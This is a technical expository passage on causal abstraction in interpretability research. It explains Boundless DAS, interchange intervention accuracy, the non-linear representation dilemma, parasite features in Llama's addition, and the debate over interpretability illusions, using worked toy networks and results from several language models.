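DAS still requires the researcher to choose the subspace size. With 1,024 dimensions, a single variable has 1,024 possible sizes, each needing its own training run, so in practice people try only a few. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) mentions that standard DAS still requires this choice. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the sizes along with the rotation.

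They put the rotated coordinates in a row and gave each variable j a stretch of the row between two movable boundaries, bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁. The share of coordinate i that comes from the source is

mᵢ = σ((i − bⱼ)/β) × σ((bⱼ₊₁ − i)/β),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The rest of the coordinate, 1 − mᵢ, comes from the base. While β is large, coordinates near a boundary are a blend of the two, so gradient descent can tell which way to move the boundary. Training gradually shrinks β towards zero, which makes the edges sharp. For the final evaluation, every coordinate comes entirely from the source or entirely from the base.

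Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA language model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given prices, and then gave the item's cost. Alpaca was right about 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues had limited the price ranges to widths between $2.50 and $7.50 because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower or wider ones.

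They wrote four high-level models that would each solve the task, and searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at the tokens from the amount onwards. The table gives the highest IIA found in the search and the approximate score with a random rotation.

| High-level model | What the aligned variables represent | Random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 50% | 90% |
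| Left and right boundary | That, and whether it is below the upper price | 50% | 86% |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 60% | 70% |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 60% | 72% |

The boundary models score 36 to 40 percentage points above a random rotation, while the others score only 10 to 12 points above it. This is good evidence that Alpaca checks the amount against the boundaries, at least compared with the alternatives on the list. When the search succeeded, each variable needed only 5% to 10% of the representation.

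The tests on changed prompts are more convincing than the main scores. Wu and colleagues trained an alignment on the range $5.49 to $8.49 and then used it, without further training, on $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 94% on the original range and 95% on the new one. An alignment from the main experiment also kept an IIA of 83% both when they added irrelevant text before the instruction and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". If DAS had merely found directions that push the output towards the word "yes", the alignment should have failed when the answer words changed.

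They also searched a LLaMA model with random weights. Depending on the token, IIA ranged from 0% to 69%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 66%. Every alignment from that search fell to 0% on the changed prompts. Transfer to new conditions therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one much more clearly than IIA on the original task did.

Even with these checks, an alignment may not be unique. Stanford NLP's *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms* notes that the price experiment produced several good locations for one variable, and raises the question of what the network would do if those locations held different values. Wu and colleagues claim only that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, which may be one of several.

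A failed search is harder to interpret. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used Boundless DAS to look for the carried digit in additions by Olmo-3-7B, an openly released language model. Swaps gave the predicted answer for only 1 of 64 new pairs at an early stage of post-training and 8 of 64 at the end, although probes could read the carry from the activations. The network may not use a carry as the high-level model assumes. Dalton also mentions non-linear representations, a poor choice of location and a failure of the optimisation as possible explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

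### What 70% might mean

Alpaca's own errors explain part of the shortfall. The high-level models always answer correctly, so those errors limit how often Alpaca can agree with them. IIA can still exceed the network's accuracy, as it did for the left boundary, because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.

Networks that make no mistakes can have intermediate scores too. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it could perfectly add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They used DAS to look in each of its 12 layers for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total. Up to layer 4, each number had its own subspace. By layer 11, only the total did. In between, the separate numbers and the sums of pairs all had partial scores, and X + Y scored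 highest among the pairs. The total scored 100% in every layer, but a model with only the total, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model, doesn't describe the steps on the way to the answer.

They ask whether an IIA of 70% means that an explanation is mostly right or completely misleading. They propose that the network may be at different stages of the computation for different inputs, so different high-level models fit different inputs. They score every pair of inputs under each model, then assign as many inputs as they can to a model that reaches a chosen IIA on them. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs assigned to the other models.

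On a task with 64 logical expressions, single models covered at most about half the inputs at an IIA of 100%. One combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. The procedure selects inputs whose swaps succeeded, so the 100% is guaranteed and only the coverage is informative. With enough models to choose from, some of that coverage could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues tested whether such a division holds for inputs outside the sample. They connected two inputs if swaps in both directions agreed with the high-level model, looked for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were connected, and trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. One of their examples clearly answers the question about partial scores. They trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c are comparisons between symbols in the input, each true half the time. Then they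 deliberately used a poor high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. At one location, DAS reached an IIA of 78%.

The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "a and b" was true. Swaps usually worked within a group and failed between groups. This is what would happen if the location held c and not the answer. The swap would then combine c from the source with "a and b" from the base, while the high-level model predicts the source's whole answer. These differ only if the source's c is false and "a and b" has different values in the two inputs, which has a probability of

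1/2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

The expected IIA is therefore 13/16, or 81%, close to the 78% Li and colleagues found. So a high-level model with the wrong variable can score nearly 80%. After they added "a and b" as a variable and repeated the procedure, they recovered the full formula and could tell that the network was not using the equivalent "(a or c) and (b or c)".

In other cases the high-level model is right only for some inputs. Li and colleagues gave the language model Gemma-2-2B ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled a particular container. In their high-level model, Gemma finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent with this in both directions. But the explanation worked well for the first three statements and the last one, and failed mainly for those in the middle. A classifier based on the network's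 features picked out new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

Finding the variables a network uses can also help predict its mistakes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) estimate whether an answer to an unfamiliar input will be correct by holding those variables fixed, varying the rest of the representation, and averaging the resulting output probabilities.

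Sorting the inputs can also produce groups whose high scores mean very little. Li and colleagues looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language spoken in a city, and IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%. Sorting produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so an intervention that did nothing would also pass. Only swaps between cities with different languages could have shown that the subspace holds the language, and most of those failed.

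## Untrained language models that pass the test

DAS searches only for rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that if any such map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every high-level model of a task passes the test on every network that solves the task. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, and these models passed perfectly although they could not do the task.

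### An alignment map as a lookup table

The theorem is about a network and a high-level model of the same task. It has five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one. This is true of texts, and of images with a fixed number of pixels and colours.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Every output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some setting of the layer's activations would produce it.
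- The network has enough layers and units to give each high-level variable its own place in the right order, with at least one unit per layer left over.
- The network solves the task.

If all five hold, some alignment map gives an IIA of 100%. The proof shows how to build it, and the steps are easy to follow in the small AND network with two hidden units. A high-level model can compute AND in a roundabout way, using a variable W that is true when the two inputs differ and outputting x₁ ∧ ¬W. This output is always correct, because x₁ is true and the inputs match exactly when both inputs are true.

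No linear map can make this high-level model pass. After any linear re-expression of the hidden layer, the output of a swap is a number that depends only on the source plus a number that depends only on the base. Call the source's number g. Because the hidden layer is linear in the inputs,

g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) = g(0, 1) + g(1, 0).

With the base (1, 1), the high-level model predicts true for the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1), and false for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both terms on the left would therefore have to be larger than both terms on the right, so the two sums could not be equal.

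An unrestricted map avoids this difficulty. We can number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4 and have the map turn the hidden state for input k into the pair (k, k). The first number plays the role of W and the second is left over. Swapping W from source 1 into base 3 gives the pair (1, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can choose the hidden state it maps back to. The high-level model predicts true, because W is false for the source (0, 0) and x₁ is true for the base (1, 0), so we choose a hidden state with a positive output, such as h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1.

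Of the 12 mixed pairs, three require a hidden state that makes the network answer true, and nine require one that makes it answer false. Infinitely many hidden states produce each answer, so each pair can be assigned a different one, which keeps the map invertible. In the other four pairs, base and source are the same, so the map returns the original hidden state and the network gives its ordinary, correct answer. All 16 pairs therefore give the right answer, and IIA is 16/16.

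This works because a pair such as (1, 3) identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the high-level model predicts. Whoever builds the map works out these predictions in advance and writes them into it. The network only turns the chosen hidden state into "true" or "false". The same method would work for any other high-level model of AND. In deeper networks, the proof goes through the layers in order, and the leftover units keep a record of the input and any earlier swaps.

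The assumptions also explain why the AND network with a single hidden unit, h = x₁ + x₂, could not pass under any map. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) give that unit the same activation, and the network has no other hidden unit. Language models are more like the two-unit network. Sutter and colleagues proved that, if we ignore rounding, a transformer (the design behind most language models) with random weights almost certainly loses no information about its input. They concede that some networks may have outputs that no activations can produce, but cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

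The resulting problem is called the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they will find whatever they look for. They also have no principled way to decide how much extra complexity in the map to accept for a higher IIA.

Some networks do store variables non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of an activation pattern gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position. But they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly.

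### Learning such maps in practice

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore replaced the rotation in DAS with a flexible, reversible neural network and trained it the same way. They measured IIA on new inputs.

The first experiment used the network that compares two pairs of objects. IIA for the two-equality model again fell from the first layer to the third with rotations, but it was nearly perfect in all three layers with non-linear maps. So the low scores in the later layers show only that no rotation could isolate the two equalities there. The information was still present in a form that a more flexible map could use.

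When the same network had random weights, the most complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps also reached high scores.

The first-object model, which stores only the identity of w, stayed at about 50% even with non-linear maps, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on just 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on those examples. With 1.28 million, it could not get above 55%, even on its training examples. The activations still contained the identity of w, because no two of the 1.28 million inputs they checked gave the same activations. But training the network had pushed together the states of inputs with the same two equalities. In the first layer, the closest states with the same equalities were about 20 times closer than the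 closest states with different equalities, while for the raw inputs the difference was only about twofold. A learned map is therefore less powerful than the one in the proof, and some wrong high-level models still fail the test.

The language models' task was indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues used four models from Pythia, a family of open language models with versions saved throughout training. The four had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest ever learned the task.

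The untrained versions of all four models had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% with non-linear maps. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible network produced a nearly perfect alignment at every stage, including before training.

These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model should fail when base and source are the same, because the swap leaves its answer unchanged. But two randomly drawn sentences are almost never the same, and the map can produce the answer for any other pair. The map also only has to produce one of two answers, because Sutter and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the two names in the sentence.

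Checking the model's ordinary accuracy would be enough to reject these passes. It would not help with a network that solves the task by a different method from the one in the high-level model. Sutter and colleagues tested this with networks whose method they had chosen themselves. The task combines three comparisons, a, b and c, and two formulas give the right answer for every input:

(a ∧ b) ∨ (b ∧ c) = b ∧ (a ∨ c).

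They trained one network to store the two bracketed parts of the left-hand formula in its second layer, and another to store b and a ∨ c. Then they looked for both formulas in both networks. With rotations, the formula that a network had learned scored about 100% from the second layer on. The other formula scored about 75% in the first network and about 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, the gap between the two formulas almost vanished in the first network and vanished completely in the second.

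This is the clearest evidence that flexible maps can hide a real difference between algorithms. It does not show as clearly that rotations would find the right algorithm elsewhere, because training had put each variable in its own neurons, where a rotation can easily find it.

### Several algorithms in one small network

Flexible maps aren't the only reason why several high-level models can pass. It can happen even when each variable has to correspond to particular neurons. For example, there are two familiar ways to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true:

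- (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b)
- (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b)

The following hand-built network has three units in its first hidden layer and two in its second:

- p = max(a − b, 0), q = max(b − a, 0), r = max(a + b − 1, 0)
- u = p + q + r, v = r
- output = u − v, which counts as true above 0.5

| Input (a, b) | p | q | r | u | v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
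| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first hidden layer, p equals a ∧ ¬b and q equals ¬a ∧ b. The contributions of r to u and v cancel, so the output is p + q. If a researcher replaces p with its value from a source input, the network answers true exactly when the source's p or the base's q is 1, as "(a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b)" predicts. In the second hidden layer, u equals a ∨ b and v equals a ∧ b. If the researcher replaces u instead, the network answers true exactly when the source's u is 1 and the base's v is 0, as "(a ∨ b) ∧ ¬(a ∧ b)" predicts. Both formulas have an IIA of 100%.

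The two formulas don't conflict in this network, because they describe different layers and a larger high-level model could include all four variables. But a researcher who had tested only one formula might have concluded that the network didn't use the other.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases systematically. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR. They listed 56 formulas for XOR but tested only two by interchange intervention. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each of the two formulas.

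They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in each part as logic gates. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. This total is larger than the 159 but means less, because an interpretation only had to fit the activations on ordinary inputs. For example, a neuron that counts how many inputs are true could be interpreted as an OR gate if values of 1 and 2 are both treated as true, or as an AND gate if only 2 is.

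The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, probably because it left fewer spare units. They could not search a large network exhaustively, but in one that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working sub-networks in the last few layers alone.

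Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may likewise be content with any explanation that works. But a claim that the network uses one algorithm and not another requires evidence against the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not by itself settle where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) avoids part of the problem by testing whether two networks share an interpretation without first finding it.

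### Whether a rock implements every program

Philosophers had a similar debate about computation in general. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if implementing a program only takes a mapping from physical states to program states, then almost anything implements almost any program. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states. If we label the first A, the second B and the third A, then by that definition the rock has run a program that goes from A to B and back to A.

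David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a matching sequence isn't enough. The system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the program's state, and the system's parts must affect each other in the way the program specifies. The labels on the rock don't meet this requirement because they cover only what the rock happened to do, not what it would have done if the program had been in a different state.

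Interchange interventions test this kind of requirement, so the theorem is also a problem for Chalmers's reply. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones. The network has separate parts and responds to every swap as the high-level model predicts, but the same is true for every other high-level model of the task.

They accept this conclusion. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if some map lets us control the network in the algorithm's terms, and the maps in the theorem do allow that. But they argue that an implementation can be genuine and still explain very little. One of their examples is a circuit for the task of comparing two pairs, which can be described with two internal variables:

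- D₁ is true when w = x.
- D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four objects.

The output copies D₂, and D₁ affects nothing. We can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as true when D₁ and D₂ have the same truth value. B₂ is true exactly when y = z, and the output is true exactly when B₁ and B₂ match. This is the two-equality model, which passes perfectly. However, swapping B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed means overwriting D₂, which already contains the answer, so few people would say that this circuit solves the task by comparing the pairs separately.

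According to Geiger and colleagues, the circuit gives us no basis for predicting new behaviour. If a child solves the task by judging each pair separately, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to succeed when one of the pairs consists of arrows. We have no reason to expect this of the circuit, because it computes the whole answer in one step.

They also point out that the maps in the theorem are complicated and that Sutter and colleagues found them very hard to learn. The maps were very hard to learn for the first-object model, but gradient descent found maps that worked well for the two-equality model and the untrained Pythia models.

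### What would make a pass informative

The most direct response is to allow only linear maps. A good reason for this restriction is that a network's layers mostly read earlier activations through weighted sums, so later layers can easily use a variable that a linear map can isolate. A linear map also can't supply a missing logical operation, as the failure of W in the AND network shows. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, IIA with linear maps rose roughly along with accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

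With this restriction, wrong high-level models can fail, so a pass is evidence again. But the test can't show whether the network stores its variables linearly. Even linear maps can pass the test with variables that the network doesn't use, as Sutter and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features*. The restriction also doesn't make the explanation unique, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 alignments without using rotations.

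*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes further restrictions. Each high-level variable should have a separate group of detailed variables, the score should penalise translations that ignore real causal influences, and the tests should include interventions on several variables at once. The paper acknowledges that these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

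Another response is to test the alignment on inputs that the map has never seen. A lookup table has no entries for new inputs, so a map like the one in the proof should fail this test. For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another. They could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, so its earlier perfect scores had depended on particular names. In the trained model, non-linear maps still scored 100% and linear maps did reasonably well.

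New inputs have to differ enough from the old ones, though. The random equality network's 80% and the wrong formulas' near-perfect scores were also measured on new inputs, but those inputs were random vectors from the same distribution as the old ones. A map could therefore learn something general about them without learning anything about the network's own method. A test with unfamiliar names, or with the changed price ranges on which Alpaca's alignment still worked, is much harder to pass by accident. But Sutter and colleagues tried only one high-level model on the unfamiliar names, so their result distinguishes the trained network from the untrained one and doesn't show whether a rival algorithm would have done equally well.

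Comparing a trained network with a random one of the same design shows how much of the score the map can achieve when the network has learned nothing. For Pythia with familiar names and non-linear maps, the random network also scores 100%, so the same score after training is no evidence of what the network learned. With unfamiliar names, the trained network scores much higher, and training must be responsible for the difference, but the comparison can't establish which algorithm the network learned. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training their activations had become concentrated in a few directions, which made the information harder for the map to extract.

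Measuring how complex a map must be for the high-level model to pass may be more informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was enough from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers became sufficient as training went on, and a rotation was nearly enough by the end. We would expect this if the network gradually learned to perform computations that the map had been performing. Readers can see this change when researchers report IIA for a range of maps, but not from a single score.

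Simplicity has limits as a criterion, however. Researchers debating the same issue for probes proposed controls for memorisation, curves of accuracy against complexity, and measures of description length, but didn't agree on one. A simple map can also be misleading. For example, the map that turns D₁ and D₂ into the two-equality model needs only a single comparison. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring smaller explanations didn't identify a unique one in their networks, and they doubt that one additional node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

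## The carried digit in a language model's addition

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues found what looks like a false pass in Llama-3.1-8B's two-digit addition. Using a linear alignment map, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they could overwrite the carried digit and get the predicted answer. But further checks suggest that Llama doesn't use the part they overwrote when it adds.

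The high-level model is the method children learn in school. It adds the units digits, sets the carry to 1 if their sum is more than 9, and adds the tens digits and the carry. For the base 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For the source 18 + 11, the carry is 0. Replacing only the carry in the base lowers the tens digit from 9 to 8 and leaves the units digit unchanged, so the high-level model predicts 81. A swap with no effect would give 91, and one that transferred the source's whole answer would give 29.

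### Searching for the carry with rotations

The task comes from *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues that compares ways of locating high-level variables in language models. DAS had the best average score across layers for every combination of variable and model they tried except the carry in Gemma 2. Most of the other methods selected from ready-made parts, such as neurons or sparse autoencoder features.

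DAS did poorly on the carry in both models. In Llama its IIA averaged 54% and reached 65% in the best layer, which Mueller and colleagues describe as only faint signs of success. In Gemma 2 the best layer scored 35%, no better than chance. They think the results differ because a two-digit number is a single token in Llama but not in Gemma. By comparison, DAS reached 91% in Llama for a variable that stores the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

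Dalton's search for the carry in Olmo-3-7B also used rotations and did even worse. Mueller and colleagues, like Dalton, think the variable may be missing or stored non-linearly. The possibility of non-linear storage is a good reason to try a more flexible map.

### How gender can seem to control a verb

Sutter and colleagues illustrate the risk with a deliberately absurd high-level model in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. No competent English speaker follows this rule, and a competent language model shouldn't either.

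Suppose two numbers describe the relevant part of a network's state. The first encodes the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and the network ignores it when choosing a verb. The second controls the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. "The man next to the counter" might produce the state (−1, −0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" the state (1, −0.5). The network continues both with "is".

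Now take the man as the base and the woman as the source, and swap only the component along the 45° line between the two axes. For a state (g, n), this component is (g + n)/√2, so it is −1.5/√2 for the base and 0.5/√2 for the source. Replacing one with the other adds 1 to both coordinates:

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5).

The verb number is now positive, so the network continues with "are", although the verb was singular in both sentences. Gender didn't influence the verb in either one. The swap linked gender to the verb by adding part of the difference in gender to the verb number. Swapping in the other direction gives (0, −1.5), which is singular, as the absurd rule predicts.

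If the researcher swapped both coordinates, the result would be (1, −0.5), the woman's ordinary state, and the verb would stay singular. The effect depends on moving the state only part of the way.

The network's ordinary behaviour is still evidence against the rule. A swap between two feminine subjects changes nothing, so the verb is singular when it should be plural under the rule. When Sutter and colleagues tested the rule on real models, they required only that such swaps leave the verb probabilities unchanged. Llama's ordinary answers to addition problems agree with the school method, so they provide no such evidence against it.

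### Three conditions for a false pass

Any swap of one coordinate under a linear map has the form

h′ = h(b) + [r · (h(s) − h(b))] w,

where h(b) and h(s) are the base and source states. The vector r is the direction from which the swap reads a difference, and w is the direction in which it writes that difference. A rotation forces r and w to be the same vector of length 1. If gender and verb number are perpendicular, a rotation can therefore change the verb number by at most half the gap between the genders. That was enough in the example, where the gap was 2. If the genders were at −0.4 and 0.4, the most a rotation could do is raise the verb number from −0.5 to −0.1, which is still singular.

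A general linear map only has to satisfy r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), it would add the whole gap of 0.8 to the verb number, raising it to 0.3, which is plural. A larger second entry in w would amplify the gap.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

- One direction separates the inputs, so that those with different values of the proposed variable lie on opposite sides.
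- Another direction steers the output, so that pushing the state far enough along it produces one answer or the other.
- The two groups of inputs are compact and far enough apart. A single amplification factor must then be able to push every swap between groups past the steering threshold without pushing any swap within a group across it.

The two directions can't be parallel but can be perpendicular, and the network doesn't have to connect them in any way. The proof also requires the network's ordinary answers to be right, because a swap within a group doesn't change those answers. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions, including a wider gap between the groups.

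They call the result a parasite feature. These maps only have to read one direction and write to another, whereas the maps in their earlier theorem about non-linear alignment could store the right answer for every swap.

The conditions seem easy to meet. Sutter and colleagues tested the gender rule on Pythia-1B, using 400 pairs of sentences for training and 50 new pairs for evaluation. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear map of just two of the rotated coordinates. Swapping one of those coordinates strongly shifted the verb in the predicted direction. Plain rotations had a weaker but not negligible effect.

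In Qwen2-1.5B, the richer map changed the odds between singular and plural verbs about 17-fold in its best layer, compared with about 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map changed the odds about 12-fold, so rotations aren't always a safeguard.

They also made the topic of a sentence control its apparent sentiment in Llama. Replacing "breakfast" with "concert" in this way, or the reverse, shifted the odds of "positive" versus "negative" about 37-fold on average, although the adjectives in both sentences expressed the same sentiment.

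### What the swaps in Llama did

Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map for the carry on 34,400 pairs of addition problems and evaluated it on 1,000 new ones. It worked best in layer 20, where it usually produced the predicted answer, while rotations mostly failed. Llama might store a real carry in a way that needs the slightly richer map, so this result alone doesn't show a problem.

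They therefore examined the plane formed by the two special coordinates. For each of many points in the plane, they picked a random addition problem, moved its state to that point, and recorded how the answer changed. Problems with and without a carry formed two separate groups along one diagonal. Moving a state along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. Both groups lay in a middle region where the answer didn't change.

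So moving a problem with a carry to where problems without one normally lie does not change its answer. If position in this plane were Llama's record of the carry, moving a problem from one group to the other should have changed the answer by 10. The successful swaps instead push the state off to the side, as in the gender example.

Sutter and colleagues emphasise that the separating and steering directions are perpendicular. The right angle is weaker evidence than the position of the groups, because the linear map was not constrained to preserve angles.

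The control used the same kind of map, trained on genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B, where "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". States for singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and likewise for plurals. One direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output, so the method doesn't make every feature look parasitic.

In the most convincing check, Sutter and colleagues used the same addition problems but trained new maps so that changing the carry would change the answer by 1, 2 or any other amount up to 9. The maps were at least 96.6% accurate for every amount. No sensible method of addition subtracts 3 when the carry disappears, so these alignments can't describe how Llama adds. The success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that Llama uses the school method, because the same procedure would have succeeded with almost any number.

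### Removing the plane

Sutter and colleagues tested whether Llama needs this plane for addition by deleting each state's component in the plane and letting Llama finish the calculation. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12% across ten planes.

The drop is far smaller than losing the carry would cause. If the digits are random, 45% of problems have a carry from the units column, so a network that never carried from that column would get only about 55% of the answers right.

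Even so, Sutter and colleagues don't treat this as proof. Other researchers have found that language models can compensate for a removed component, with later parts taking over work they don't normally do. Llama could also keep a second copy of the carry elsewhere. Removal can therefore show that a part is unnecessary without showing that the network never uses it. The check also isn't possible for the gender rule, because Pythia doesn't follow that rule and so has no performance to lose.

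### The dispute about interpretability illusions

Parasite features generalize a problem that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) called an interpretability illusion. The paper's simplest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden state is (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The unit h₁ has no effect on the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, and the paper calls such a unit dormant. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

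Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Swapping h₃ makes the output 5, as it should. Swapping the component along the sum of the h₁ and h₂ directions also makes the output 5, because it turns the base state (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap takes the difference between base and source from h₁, which the output ignores, and writes it into h₂, which is normally 0.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. They used DAS to find directions that store which name came first. They searched the neurons of an MLP layer that earlier work had not assigned a significant role in the task, and separately the residual stream just after that layer. Swapping the activation along each direction was supposed to make the model prefer the wrong name.

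| What the swap replaced | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

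A reduction of more than 100% means the model scored the wrong name higher on average. For the MLP, the ignored part is the component that its output weights cancel. For the residual stream, it is the component that the three attention heads mainly responsible for copying the name don't read.

The effect in the MLP layer came mostly from combining an ignored direction with one that is normally quiet. Swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so training can't explain them. The direction in the residual stream passed every check, and the researchers consider it a faithful account of how GPT-2 does the task.

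Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the group behind DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that ordinary states usually vary partly in directions that don't affect later layers, and they consider this a fact about the network's geometry, not an illusion. They apply the main test to h₃, the unit that Makelov and colleagues consider obviously genuine. After they remove the part of h₃'s direction that doesn't affect later layers, the swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, so h₃ would fail the test too.

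The swap gives 1.8 when the remaining direction is left at its shortened length, and 5 when it is scaled back to length 1. With that rescaling, the swap also gives 5 for the sum of h₁ and h₂, so both directions pass the test. Without it, the genuine direction keeps 20% of its effect and the supposedly illusory one keeps 40%. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

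Wu and colleagues criticize the measure used in the GPT-2 experiment, because a swap that lowered the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve the model's preference without changing its answer. They consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find anything. Their own search also scored about 4% in the MLP layer, and it scored 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues defend the more sensitive measure because several components often contribute to one answer, so three components, each with an effect the size of that swap's, could together change it.

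Both groups conclude that this MLP layer does little or nothing for the task. They disagree about whether the DAS result there was misleading or just a low score. The carry is a harder case for defenders of the method, because the swaps in Llama had a high success rate on new problems.

Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to make a larger version of GPT-2 output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and again the effect disappeared without the ignored part. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions was trained on a single pair of facts. DAS could then succeed by learning to return the source's answer, which would not show how the network stores facts in general.

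### States that arise only under intervention

In the copying network, the swap works by activating a unit that is always inactive on real inputs. Grant and colleagues give another example, a small network with three hidden units that answers "A" if any of them is active. On inputs of class A, either the first or the second unit is active, but the third never is. Researchers often try to change a network's answer from one class to another by adding the average difference between the two classes' states. Doing this to one of the class B states produces "A", but only because the third unit becomes active while the other two stay inactive.

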